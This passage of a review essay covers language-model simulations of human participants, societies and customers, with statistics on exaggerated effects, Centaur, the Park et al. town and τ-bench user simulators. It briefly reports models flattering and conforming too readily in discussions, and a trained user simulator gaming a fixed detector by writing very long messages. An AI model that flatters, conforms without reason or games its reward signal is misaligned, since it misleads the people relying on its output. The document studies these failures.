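Suppose a treatment raises people's average answer by 0.3 points and their standard deviation is 1.5, so the true $d$ is 0.2. If a simulation exaggerates the difference to 0.45 points and halves the standard deviation to 0.75, the simulated $d$ is 0.6, which is three times too large. The required sample size is proportional to $1/d^2$, so a study planned from the simulation would recruit only one ninth of the participants it needs.

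| Standardised effect used for planning | People per group | Actual power |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (simulation) | 44 | 15% |
| 0.3 (simulated difference, human standard deviation) | 175 | 46% |
| 0.2 (true effect) | 393 | 80% |

A researcher who trusted the simulation would most likely find no significant effect and might abandon a treatment that works. If the result were significant, the observed effect would be at least twice the true one, because with 44 people per group only an observed effect of about 0.42 or more is significant.

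The second row shows a partial remedy, which is to use the human standard deviation from an earlier survey. Researchers often know this figure, and using it removes the error from variance compression. The difference between the groups is still exaggerated, so the planned sample is still less than half the size it should be. Dividing every simulated effect by two would suit Ashokkumar and colleagues' experiments, but no single divisor will work for every study. In Park and colleagues' five experiments, simulated effects were typically about five to eight times too large.

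### Interactions and sensitive topics

Simulations reproduce main effects more often than interactions, such as an apology that calms customers only if the delay was short. Cui and colleagues report success rates of 46% to 63% for interactions. *Using Large Language Models to Create AI Personas for Replication* (2024) tested 111 main effects and 22 interactions from published media research. *Recalibrating the Compass* (2025), a review of such replications, reports that 76% of those main effects and 27% of the interactions were reproduced. The 27% figure is imprecise because it represents only about six successes.

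Interactions are also harder to establish in experiments with people, because estimating an interaction requires subtracting one treatment effect from another, which combines the chance error in both. Some published interactions may therefore be false, and a simulation would be correct not to reproduce those.

Results are also much weaker on race, gender and ethics. Cui and colleagues found that the models tended to choose ethically safe answers even when told to ignore social norms. Suppose an experiment tests whether the name on a job application affects who gets an interview. If the model treats every applicant fairly because its developers trained it to, the simulation will show no discrimination even if real employers do discriminate. Such a simulation also couldn't show whether a new hiring form reduces discrimination.

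Studies of behaviour outside the laboratory have a similar weakness. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) describes an automated system that turns published field experiments into forecasting questions. *Simulating Public Opinion* reports that GPT-4 picked the correct outcome about 78% of the time, but did worse on questions involving gender or settings outside the West.

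In the 70 American survey experiments, by contrast, GPT-4 was broadly accurate across demographic groups. Bickley notes some differences in accuracy favouring white and Republican samples. Pew's digital twins, however, had especially large errors for Republicans, so predicting a group's opinions may be a different skill from predicting how a message will change them.

### Economic games

In the ultimatum game, a standard economics experiment, one player proposes how to split \$10 and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, both get nothing. Someone who cared only about money would accept a single dollar, but many people turn down such offers as unfair.

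Language models often come closer than people do to the self-interested behaviour that economic theory predicts, as Hullman and colleagues found in several comparisons. Some researchers treat agreement with theory as a sign of a good simulation, which is reasonable only where the theory describes real behaviour. It does not in the ultimatum game, so a simulation that matched the theory perfectly there would be wrong about people.

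Models can still reproduce the effect of changing a game, even if their choices differ from people's. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) tested 11 models on nine laboratory experiments in operations management. In the newsvendor problem, where a seller must order stock before knowing how much customers will want, nearly all the models reproduced the finding about how a product's profit affects the size of the order. They did worse on experiments in which four players interact. Larger and newer models generally did better, but almost every model failed to reproduce at least one experiment, most often a study of how waiting times affect what consumers buy.

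Prompts might make simulated participants less calculating. Li and colleagues told participants to reason with limited attention and to weigh the loss of privacy against the benefits, and scores improved for every kind of persona. But the scoring partly rewards larger effects, so the improvement doesn't prove that the participants behaved more like humans.

Simulated participants can also err by being too unselfish. The models in Cui and colleagues' scenarios leaned towards ethical answers, and Park and colleagues' fine-tuned model contributed too much money in their games. Whether a model acts selfishly or ethically may depend on whether the prompt reads like an economics problem or a moral one.

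### Centaur and other fine-tuned models

Fine-tuning a model on real experiments is an obvious way to make it respond more like people. In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on Psych-101, a collection of 160 psychology experiments written out as text, with more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people. In many of the experiments, participants repeat a choice and learn from the results, such as which of two slot machines pays better. The model learned to predict each choice from the instructions and everything the participant had done so far.

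The main measure was negative log-likelihood, $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the choice the person made. A model that gives 50% to each of two options scores 0.69, and one that gives 80% to the option the person chose scores 0.22, so lower is better. On participants who were not in its training data, Centaur beat nearly all the specialised models that psychologists had built for the individual experiments.

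Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur on whole experiments that were left out of its training data. One changed the story in a familiar task from spaceships to magic carpets, another added a third slot machine, and another tested logical reasoning, which the training data did not cover. Centaur predicted people's choices in these experiments better than the original Llama did.

Predicting a participant's next choice is easier than simulating the participant from the start. If someone has picked the left-hand machine nine times in a row, they will probably pick it again, and a model can predict this from the earlier choices alone. Binz and colleagues therefore also ran Centaur on its own earlier choices and compared the resulting patterns with those of people. Hullman and colleagues describe this as a stricter test.

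Researchers disagree about how far these results extend. The published paper claims that Centaur can simulate behaviour in "any experiment expressible in natural language". *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) tested Centaur and other models on small wording changes that greatly alter meaning. "The nurse gave him the drug he had asked for" and "the nurse gave him the drug he had not asked for" differ by one word, but most people would judge the two acts very differently. The models' answers diverged notably from people's, and fine-tuning on psychology experiments did not prevent this. This matters for simulated experiments because treatment and control texts often differ by only a few words.

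*Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur can't be the unified model of cognition its creators describe, because it predicts behaviour without proposing any mechanism of thought. This is a strong objection to using Centaur as a theory of the mind. For someone who only wants forecasts, the wording errors are a bigger worry, since a forecast can be accurate without an explanation.

Other teams have fine-tuned models on experiments closer to ordinary social science. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 2.9 million responses from 400,491 people in 210 experiments (*Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*). In studies the model had not been trained on, its predictions matched the distribution of human answers 36% more closely than before fine-tuning.

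Chiron's training addresses variance compression. Journals usually report only averages, standard deviations and effects, so Ye and colleagues edited responses from several language models until each group matched the published figures. They then trained Chiron on many different answers to the same prompt, which taught it how widely people's answers spread. Its small errors on the 15 held-out experiments suggest that the method works, at least for similar scenario experiments from the same journals.

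### Results the models could not have read

Published experiments are probably in the models' training data, as *Large Language Models: An Applied Econometric Framework* (2024) points out, so a successful simulation may be partly recall. Holding an experiment out of fine-tuning doesn't rule this out, because the pre-training data may have included a description of it. This applies to the held-out tests of Centaur and Chiron. Recall is also possible for Cui and colleagues' experiments and the 133 media effects, which came from published studies.

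The best evidence against recall is from Ashokkumar and colleagues. Some of the 70 survey experiments had not been published or posted online when GPT-4's training data ended, and the correlations for these remained high. GPT-4 may have read about similar experiments, but a researcher would want it to use them to predict a new one. The results are now public, so a fair test of a 2026 model needs new experiments.

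Writing new materials offers weaker protection. For *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans and Replicate Human Subject Studies* (2022), Aher, Arriaga and Kalai wrote their own general-knowledge questions and garden path sentences, which lead readers to misread the grammar at first. A well-known example is "The old man the boat", where "man" is a verb. They also invented a scenario similar to Milgram's obedience experiment, in which an authority figure told participants to give another person electric shocks. New wording stops a model from repeating a transcript, but a model trained on accounts of Milgram's experiment could still recognise the situation and predict how it is supposed to end.

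## Do groups of interacting agents behave like groups of people?

The simulated people in the previous sections answered alone. In a simulated group, each agent's words go into the other agents' prompts, so one agent's mistake can affect what the others say. Researchers use such groups to study how rumours spread, how opinions polarise and how a town responds to a crisis. The groups often look convincing, but many studies never compare them with real people, and in the most direct comparison, the agents agreed too readily.

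### Memory, reflection and planning

Each of the 25 characters in Park and colleagues' 2023 game town began as a paragraph about a job, a family and some acquaintances. The system split the paragraph into separate memories and then added whatever the character saw, did or heard. Before a character acts or speaks, the system scores every memory against the current situation:

$$\text{score}=\text{recency}+\text{importance}+\text{relevance}$$

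Recency falls by 0.5% for every game hour since the system last retrieved the memory. The language model rates importance from 1 to 10 when the memory is created, such as 2 for tidying a room and 8 for asking someone on a date. The system measures relevance by comparing embeddings of the memory and the current situation. Embeddings are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. The system then rescales each of the three measures to run from 0 to 1 and adds them.

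Suppose Isabella, who works at the café, has only three memories when her friend Maria asks about the party they are planning.

| Memory | Hours since last retrieved | Importance | Similarity to the situation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maria offered to help decorate | 2 | 6 | 0.9 | 0.98 + 0.57 + 1 = 2.55 |
| Isabella's sister got engaged | 48 | 9 | 0.5 | 0 + 1 + 0.43 = 1.43 |
| The refrigerator is empty | 1 | 2 | 0.2 | 1 + 0 + 0 = 1.00 |

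Maria's offer goes into the prompt first, and the other memories follow if there is room. The system measures recency from the last time it retrieved a memory, so memories that a character frequently uses stay easy to find.

Retrieval alone doesn't let a character draw general conclusions. When someone asked Klaus, a student, which acquaintance he would like to spend an hour with, retrieval alone led him to choose the dormitory neighbour he passed most often. The system corrects this with a reflection step, which runs whenever the importance ratings of recent events total more than 150. This happened two or three times a day. The system gives the model the character's 100 latest memories and prompts it for three questions those memories could answer. It then retrieves memories for each question, and the model writes conclusions that cite them. Klaus's reflections recorded that he and Maria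 both cared about research, and he then chose her.

Planning stops characters from repeating themselves. When the model chose actions one at a time without a plan, a character named Klaus ate lunch at 12:00, 12:30 and 1:00. The full system first outlines the day in five to eight parts, then divides it into hours and then into actions of 5 to 15 minutes. At each step, the system also uses the model to choose whether the character should continue with the plan or react to what it can see. If the character reacts, the system rewrites the rest of the plan.

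### The Valentine's Day party

The researchers had Isabella intend to hold a party at the café from 5 to 7 p.m. on 14 February, and gave Maria a crush on Klaus. They scripted nothing else about the party. Isabella invited customers and friends as she met them and spent the afternoon of the 13th decorating. Maria agreed to help, and that night she invited Klaus.

By the end of the two simulated days, 12 characters besides Isabella knew about the party, and the researchers found the conversation in which each had heard of it. Five of the 12 came. Of the other seven, three said they were busy, including a painter preparing for a show, and four said they were interested but never added the party to their plans.

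The share of pairs of agents who knew of each other also rose from 17% to 74%, or from about 50 of the 300 possible pairs to 222. Without a real town for comparison, we can't tell whether that is too many for two days, or whether five guests out of 12 is too few. The figures also come from one simulation, and another run might have had no guests at all.

### The believability ranking

The paper's main evaluation tested the characters one at a time. Each of 100 judges watched a replay of one character's life and could read all of its memories. The judge then read five interview questions, one each on self-knowledge, memory, plans, reactions and reflections, and ranked five answers for each question by believability. Park and colleagues converted the rankings into ratings with TrueSkill, a system for rating players of online games.

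| Source of the answers | Rating |
|---|---|
| Full system | 29.89 |
| Without reflections | 26.88 |
| Without reflections or plans | 25.64 |
| Human role-players | 22.95 |
| Without any memory stream | 21.21 |

Every difference was statistically significant except the one between the crowdworkers who played the characters and the agents with no memory stream. The crowdworkers were therefore a weak benchmark. Park and colleagues intended them to represent basic competence, not the best a person could do.

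The ranking is good evidence that memory, planning and reflection each make interview answers more believable. The paper puts the gap between the top and bottom rows at eight standard deviations, but this isn't comparable with the effect sizes in earlier sections. Its standard deviation measures uncertainty about a rating, which shrinks as more judges take part, rather than how much the judges disagreed. The ranking is no evidence about how the group behaves, because a judge could find every character believable in an interview even if news spread through the town far too fast.

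### Larger simulations and their evidence

Later projects moved agents into social networks, epidemics, wars between countries and the game Minecraft, where one team tracked the spread of a religion. Much of their evidence is that the results look plausible. In *Simulating Public Administration Crisis*, Xiao, Yin and Shan (2023) put more than a hundred agents in an island town and contaminated its water supply with lead. They ran the simulation again to check that agents moved around the town in much the same way, and found a correlation of 0.94. This shows that the simulation is repeatable, but the agents could still behave unlike people in every run.

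Other researchers check whether a simulation reproduces a known social regularity. This is stronger evidence when the simulation could easily have failed. According to Larooij and Törnberg's review, one team validated its simulation with the friendship paradox, the finding that people have fewer friends on average than their friends do. This is almost mathematically certain in a network of mutual friendships, so agents who chose their friends at random would also pass the test. For example, if Ann is friends with Bob, Cat and Dan, who have no other friends, the four people average 1.5 friends each. Ann's friends have one friend each, while the only friend of Bob, Cat and Dan is Ann, who has three. Averaged across the four people, their friends have 2.5 friends.

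The herd effect, in which an early like or dislike on a post influences later readers, is a harder regularity to reproduce. OASIS, a simulation of social media, reproduced it on a copy of Reddit, but the effect was stronger among agents than among people, a difference that checking only the direction of the effect would miss.

The best evidence comes from testing simulations on data that their designers held back. One shopping simulation gave its agents part of real customers' Amazon purchase histories, then compared the agents' later purchases with the rest of those histories. *S2-MAS* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model on 2.9 million survey examples about household finance and tested it on respondents left out of the training. The model predicted 74.6% of their answers, while always choosing the most common answer to each question predicted 71.8%.

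The team then used the model to simulate 12 million households, each deciding whether to borrow for a large purchase. No household could see what another had done, so this was a very large silicon sample, not an interacting society. Despite the sample's size, all 2.4 million households whose decision maker was 65 or older put off the purchase, whatever their income. In a smaller test of the same decision, raising the purchase price and the credit limit by 50% increased average spending by 17,148 yuan with English prompts and by 1,194 yuan with Chinese prompts.

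Li and colleagues also compared forecasts with the recorded spending of 1,060 real households in 2018. They could not rule out that some of these households had appeared in earlier training data. The models simulated only the last four months of the year, and the forecast used each household's earlier spending for the first eight. The most accurate model's average error was 2.1% smaller than the error from assuming that every household would spend the same as before. Its average forecast was 19.7% too low.

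In the same model's simulation of the tax cut, the average household received an extra 221 yuan and, strangely, responded by spending 904 yuan less. A government that chose this model for its forecasting record would have concluded that cutting taxes reduces spending.

### Validation in published studies

Larooij and Törnberg reviewed 35 simulations in which language-model agents interact and are meant to behave like people. They recorded the main methods each study used to validate its results, and some studies used more than one.

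| Main method of validation | Studies |
|---|---|
| Resemblance to known social patterns | 14 |
| Judgement by experts, crowdworkers or language models | 12 |
| Comparison with human data | 12 |
| Comparison with other simulations | 2 |
| Internal consistency | 1 |

Fifteen studies relied entirely on subjective validation, meaning someone's judgement that the behaviour looked right, and 22 relied mainly on it. Some used one language model to judge another's output. One person classified all the studies, so a few might be misclassified, but that is unlikely to change the overall pattern.

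*LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) reviewed 21 papers and found a somewhat better record, with 14 making some comparison with real data. Studies of games and economic behaviour could draw on decades of human experiments for comparison, while studies of social networks and culture often had no direct human benchmark.

A comparison with human data can still test the wrong thing. Suppose a researcher simulates a social network to find out whether a new ranking algorithm would make it less hostile. Larooij and Törnberg point out that such studies often check whether the agents' posts are written like real ones. But the algorithm's effect depends much more on which posts people share and how they respond to what they see, so a simulation could match the writing style perfectly and still predict the wrong effect.

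Many studies also fail to check how much their results vary by chance. *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025), an earlier version of Larooij and Törnberg's review, noted that most relied on a single run. *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* (2026) describes a related habit of presenting a few selected transcripts as evidence of realism.

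Cost was once a good excuse for not repeating simulations. Simulating two days in the 2023 town cost thousands of dollars. By June 2025, a simulation with 100 agents and 100,000 short calls to a model cost about \$5 at OpenAI's lowest prices, so 20 repeat runs would have cost \$100. Testing how the results depend on the settings is more expensive, because five settings with three values each make 243 combinations. Ten runs of each would cost about \$12,000.

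The literature is growing faster than reviewers can assess it. *The Silicon Society Cookbook* (2026) reports that a Google Scholar search for "LLM social simulation" on 31 March 2026 returned 4,200 results for 2026 alone. Many of those results may not be simulations, but reviews of 35 and 21 studies from 2025 are still a limited guide to current practice.

### Agreement and accumulated errors

In *DEBATE*, Chuang, Tu and colleagues (2025) compared groups of agents with groups of people. They recruited 2,832 Americans, put them in groups of four and gave each group one of 107 divisive topics, such as whether euthanasia can be justified. Participants privately rated their agreement from 1 to 6 and gave their reasons. In each of three rounds, they were paired with a different member of their group, wrote a short public post and then chatted with their partner for four minutes. After the last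 round, they privately rated their agreement again. The researchers dropped groups with incomplete or invalid answers, which left 697 groups with 2,788 people.

The researchers built a digital twin of each participant from that person's demographics, opening opinion, reasons and first post, and let the twins hold the rest of the discussion. They tried seven language models. When the models had no further training, the twins' opinions converged much more than the participants' did. The twins had started with the participants' real opinions, so the difference arose during the discussion.

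Fine-tuning three small models on the human discussions brought convergence closer to the human level, even for groups and topics not in the training data. Individual opinions still changed differently than they did in the human discussions.

A slight excess of agreement could become a large error in a long simulation. Suppose that in every round, each member of a group moves a fixed fraction $w$ of the way towards the group's average opinion. After $t$ rounds, the share of the original spread that remains is

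$$(1-w)^t$$

| Movement towards the average in each round | Spread left after 3 rounds | Spread left after 30 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 86% | 21% |
| 15% | 61% | 0.8% |

After 30 rounds, the first group still disagrees and the second is nearly unanimous. Real people may stop changing their opinions once they have heard the arguments, so the table only illustrates how the error could grow. The human discussions lasted less than half an hour, so testing a simulation of a month would require a longer benchmark.

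The convergence has several possible causes. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026) lists findings from earlier studies of models that debate each other to reach better answers. Models may flatter or conform, change position under pressure that doesn't justify it, or give in to a more assertive model. Similar debaters can also settle on a view that most of them already held. Most simulated societies are vulnerable to this last problem because one language model often plays every agent.

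Some agents that seem to have been persuaded would have changed their answers without hearing from anyone else. As a control, *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) had models reconsider their answers without seeing any others, and they sometimes changed them. A simulation of persuasion needs the same control. If 30 of 100 agents change their minds after a discussion, and 20 would have done so after just being asked again, the discussion accounts for only about 10 of the changes.

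Characters in the 2023 town already agreed with each other too readily. Others suggested that Isabella turn her party into a Shakespeare reading or a professional networking event. Neither suited her, but she rarely said no, and she later told an interviewer that she was very interested in literature. Park and colleagues suspected that the model's post-training had made the characters too polite and cooperative.

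Interaction can also magnify errors unrelated to agreement. In a silicon sample, one respondent's random exaggeration may cancel out another's understatement, but in a network the next agent receives the exaggeration as information. If every agent makes a rumour 5% more alarming before passing it on, the rumour is 63% more alarming after ten retellings. Agents that run on the same model are likely to lean in the same direction, so their errors build up instead of cancelling. The unusually strong herd effect in OASIS would make this worse, because a mistaken early reaction would influence agents more than it would people.

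### Exploring mechanisms without predicting

Defenders of simulation can reply that a model doesn't have to predict anything to be useful. This argument is much older than language models. Since the 1970s, social scientists have built agent-based models, in which simple agents follow programmed rules and the researcher observes the resulting pattern. In Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, households of two kinds move if too few of their neighbours are like them. Strongly segregated neighbourhoods can form even if every household would be content as a local minority.

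Schelling's model is valuable because it proves that mild preferences are enough to produce segregation, which many people wouldn't expect. It doesn't represent any real city or prove that mild preferences are the actual cause of segregation, and critics object that it leaves out racism and discriminatory lending. An agent-based model can identify a sufficient explanation, but other mechanisms might produce the same pattern.

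Critics argued as early as 1967 that we can learn nothing about a real system from an unvalidated simulation. The demand for validation grew in the 2010s, when digital records gave researchers far more data to test against. Attempts to replicate agent-based models almost always failed, and some published findings turned out to be caused by software bugs. Researchers could still defend a detailed model that was carefully calibrated against data, or a model so simple that anyone could see why it produced its result. The political scientist Robert Axelrod argued for simple models when the aim is to understand a basic process.

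Larooij and Törnberg argue that both defences are hard to apply to language-model agents. Few studies have calibrated these agents to real people, and the agents are far from simple. In Schelling's model, a researcher can raise the number of similar neighbours a household wants and see exactly what changes. If language-model agents segregate, the cause could be their personas, the wording of the prompt, a bias in the model or text about Schelling's work in its training data. The reply that defends Schelling's model is therefore a poor defence of most simulations with language models.

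The known errors matter more for some uses than for others. A researcher might simulate discussions between members of opposing parties to find out whether talking reduces polarisation. If the agents converge too readily, the simulation will almost certainly show a reduction, and that result would reflect the model's training more than the effect of discussion. Calling the study exploratory wouldn't help, because the error affects the mechanism being studied.

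Researchers can make a claim about mechanisms more credible by experimenting on the simulation. If a pattern arises because agents copy popular posts, it should disappear when researchers hide the number of likes, but remain when they change the language model or prompt. Such tests can establish what causes the pattern in the simulation. Finding out whether people copy popular posts in the same way still requires human data, though a small experiment on that one behaviour may be enough, without a record of a whole society.

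Larooij and Törnberg also see a use for language-model agents in simulating how people respond to stories and to the names they give events, which is hard to do with simpler agents. For example, depositors may rush to withdraw their savings because a newspaper has called yesterday's queue a bank run. A rule-based agent can respond to its neighbours' behaviour by counting the people in the queue, but a language-model agent can also respond to the newspaper's wording.

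## Do simulated users give a fair test of an AI system?

Many companies now use AI agents to deal with their customers. These agents are language models that can use software tools, for example to look up an order or issue a refund. This section is about testing them with simulated customers. A test needs someone to play the customer, because what a customer types next depends on what the agent has just asked or got wrong. Hiring people is slow and expensive, and developers would have to hire them again after every change to the agent. *T1-Bench* (2026), a set of customer-service tests, avoids this by having a language model play every customer.

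If simulated customers are easier to deal with than real ones, the test scores will be too high. Two studies from 2026 checked this by replacing the simulated customers with people. Agents usually did worse with people, but the size of the gap depended on who the people were and which model had played the customers.

### How τ-bench works

Both studies used τ-bench, a benchmark that Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) built with 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. In one retail task, the simulated customer has a hidden instruction to play Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only one of these, she prefers whichever saves more money, and she wants to know both amounts. She is also in debt, sad and very brief.

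The agent can't see this instruction. It has a written shop policy, which allows only one return or exchange per delivered order, and tools for reading and changing the shop's database. A language model writes Mei's messages from the instruction and the conversation so far, and ends the conversation when it judges that she has finished. A program then passes the agent only if the final database shows a returned water bottle and no other changes, and the agent's messages contained the two amounts, \$54.04 and \$41.64.

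This rule lets the conversation vary without requiring a human judge, but each instruction must lead to exactly one correct outcome. If an instruction didn't say how the customer wanted to pay, for example, a correct agent could fail by chance. Yao and colleagues therefore ran each retail task more than 40 times and checked the tasks with low success rates for ambiguity. An agent can still pass despite making a mistake, such as returning the bottle without asking Mei for the confirmation that the policy requires.

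Yao and colleagues also measure consistency with pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of $k$ attempts at the same task. If it succeeds in $c$ of $n$ attempts, the estimate is

$$\binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

If an agent succeeds in six of eight attempts at a task, the estimated chance that it succeeds every time is 75% for one attempt, 54% for two and 21% for four. Some of the variation between attempts comes from the customer's wording, so a simulated customer who always writes in the same style could make an agent look more consistent than it is.

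### People in place of the simulator

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 American adults to play the customers in all 165 tasks, with three people per task. They then had 31 language models play the same customers. The same agent, GPT-5.2, was used throughout and succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose models, up to 77.8% of the time.

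One task, returning an air purifier, shows why. When the agent asked for a name and postcode, the human participant typed only "Daiki Johnson 80273", and later didn't know which order it was. GPT-4o, simulating the customer, gave the same details in full sentences and volunteered that it didn't have the order number. It then confirmed the item, the order and the refund method in a single message. The simulated customer needed three turns, while the human needed eight.

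| Share of customer's messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Uncertain | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Changing approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

The researchers counted most of these features by searching for words and phrases, so the figures are approximate. For example, someone who asked for a red suitcase "instead" of a blue one would count as changing approach.

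Zhou and colleagues scored simulators out of 100 on how closely they matched people, combining behaviour, success rates and customer ratings. The best simulator scored 76.0, while one group of people scored 92.7 when compared with the others. Newer models were not reliably better. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7, and the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7.

Simulated customers also gave the agent better reviews. On a survey about the conversation, GPT-5.1 rated the agent higher than the participants did, by 55% of the scale's length for how human-like it was and by 18% for the overall rating. A developer who relied on this feedback would overestimate how much customers liked the agent.

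The benchmark's pass-or-fail results also differed from the participants' judgments. Participants judged 70.6% of the failed conversations successful, and 33% of the passes failures or only partly successful. A pass on τ-bench is therefore poor evidence that the customer was satisfied. The rule isn't necessarily wrong in all these cases, since a customer may leave happy without noticing that the refund went to the wrong card.

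The participants were also only playing customers, with no real air purifier to return, so they may have read their instructions less carefully, or given up sooner, than someone who wanted the money back. Zhou and colleagues discarded conversations with poor role-playing, but some of the 14-point gap could still come from participants caring less about the outcome.

### Dialect, age and country

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) tested how much the choice of simulator affects an agent's success rate. With GPT-4o as the agent on all 115 retail tasks, the success rate was 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. A company could therefore seem to improve its agent by about 9 percentage points just by using a newer model to play the customer.

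They then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, with about 40 in most groups. Each person completed four of 18 retail tasks, again with GPT-4o as the agent. To compare them with simulated customers, also played by GPT-4o, the researchers sorted the tasks into six levels of difficulty and calculated a calibration error:

$$\sum_i w_i\,\lvert s_i^{\text{people}}-s_i^{\text{simulated}}\rvert$$

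Here $s_i$ is the agent's success rate at level $i$, and $w_i$ is the share of the human conversations at that level. Suppose two levels are equally common, and the agent does 10 points worse with people on one and 4 points better on the other. The calibration error is 7 points, because errors in opposite directions don't cancel.

| Participants | Agent's success rate | Calibration error (points) |
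|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| US, African American Vernacular English, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| US, Standard American English, 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| US, African American Vernacular English, 18–34 | 41.0% | 18.9 |
| India, 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

The agent succeeded with 50.0% of simulated users, which almost exactly matches its success rate with real speakers of Standard American English but is more than 10 points too high for speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 and over, the agent's success rates for the two dialects differed by nearly 19 points, although only 22 people in this age group spoke African American Vernacular English. The differences between countries were small enough that they could be due to chance.

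The dialect gap remained after the researchers accounted for age, education and experience with AI. But they kept only white speakers of the standard dialect and Black speakers of the African American dialect, so they can't separate the effect of dialect from other differences between these groups.

Telling the simulator where the customer lives did not reliably reduce calibration error. A prompt with a typical Indian name and a customer from Mumbai lowered the error for Indian participants by 7.9 points, but the equivalent prompt for Kenya raised the error by 8.6 points.

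### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Zhou and colleagues conclude that simulated customers make the agent's job too easy. Seshadri and colleagues agree about moderately difficult tasks but report that simulation underestimates the agent on the hardest ones. On tasks where the agent never succeeded with a simulated customer, it succeeded with 30.8% of the American participants.

Much of this apparent underestimate could come from how the researchers defined difficulty. They ran each task five times with a simulated customer, sorted the tasks by the number of successes, and used the same runs to calculate the simulated success rates. The agent's success rate with real people could therefore only match or exceed the simulated rate on tasks it had failed all five times, and only match or fall below it on tasks where it had succeeded all five times.

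Suppose simulated and real customers behave identically, and the agent succeeds with either on 20% of attempts at some task. It has a 33% chance ($0.8^5$) of failing five simulated attempts in a row. If it does, the task goes into the hardest level with a simulated success rate of zero, and the simulation appears to underestimate the agent's 20% success rate with real customers.

A rough correction is possible. If all true success rates were equally common, tasks with $c$ successes in five runs would have an average true rate of

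$$\frac{c+1}{7}$$

For the hardest tasks, the average true rate would be 14%, so chance could explain nearly half of the 30.8%. The rest may be a real underestimate, but that level had only three tasks. Chance is less likely to explain the overestimate on moderate tasks. Tasks with three successes in five runs would have an average true rate of 57%, but the agent succeeded with only 39.0% of people.

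In both studies, agents succeeded more often on average with simulated users than with real people. In Seshadri and colleagues' study, the agent's success rate with all American participants was 45.2%, about 5 points below the simulated rate. We would expect Zhou and colleagues' gap of 14 points to be larger, because it is for the most favourable of 31 simulators. The studies also used different agents and different sets of tasks. Zhou and colleagues used every task in τ-bench, whereas Seshadri and colleagues chose equal numbers from each difficulty level, which gave hard tasks more weight than they have in the full benchmark.

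Neither study had people test several agents, so neither shows whether simulated customers rank agents correctly. A simulator that added 10 points to every agent's score would not change their ranking, but easy customers probably help some agents more than others, such as those that cope badly with vague requests. Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing agents with simulators first, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds.

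### Simulators trained on real users

Zhou and colleagues tried to remedy this by asking GPT-5-mini to be a more difficult customer, but it didn't work. They told the model to reveal information gradually, express uncertainty and get frustrated after errors. Its messages became less polite, as intended, but it now sounded uncertain about twice as often as people did, and its overall score on 50 tasks fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

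A bigger model may not help much either. In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026), GPT-5 was not much better than the far smaller Qwen3-8B at passing for a real user.

*Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) describes a different approach, training a model on the human side of real chatbot conversations to write the user's next message. Such models sound more like people but tend to lose track of their assigned goals. In Zhou and colleagues' test, one such model, UserLM-8B, sometimes introduced itself as a customer service agent. The agent being tested succeeded less often with each of the four specialised simulators than with people, probably because the simulators played their roles badly. That is also an unfair test, since an agent can't return the right item for a customer who never mentions it.

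Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*, tried to solve both problems. They trained a model called UserLM-2.0 on real users' messages, then rewarded it for communicating the whole request, ending the conversation at the right time and fooling a detector trained to spot simulated users. They retrained the detector every 25 steps. When they left the detector unchanged, the simulator soon learned to fool it by writing very long messages in fewer turns.

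A conversation counted as valid if it covered at least 80% of the request, ended properly, avoided basic errors such as copying the instruction, and sounded natural.

| User | Valid conversations |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, prompted to act as a user | 6.7% |
| Best earlier trained simulator | 14.1% |
| UserLM-2.0 | 46.2% |
| Real people | 80.2% |

This is a large improvement, but the test of naturalness was lenient, because a conversation only had to pass one of three detectors. A detector trained specifically on UserLM-2.0 gave the model's conversations an average probability of 9.4% of being real. On the most complex requests, only 12.6% of the model's conversations were valid, compared with 82% of real ones. Gul and colleagues trained and tested it only on ordinary chatbot conversations, so it might not be better at simulating a τ-bench customer.

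In *MIMESIS*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) used τ-bench. They trained their simulator on human conversations, including 2,155 in which users had reported the thoughts behind their messages. They then rewarded it for reproducing 13 awkward habits of real users, such as adding requirements late or judging an answer by a standard they never mentioned. The simulator's calibration error was 6.9 points, compared with 18.8 for GPT-5.5 and 8.1 between groups of people.

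By that measure, MIMESIS is as good a stand-in as another group of people, but the comparison may be flawed. The human results match those of Zhou and colleagues, who used GPT-5.2 as the agent, while Phan and colleagues name GPT-5.5 as theirs. If the simulators faced a better agent than the people did, part of GPT-5.5's error as a simulated customer came from the agent. MIMESIS could also have matched the human success rate by being harder to deal with than real customers.

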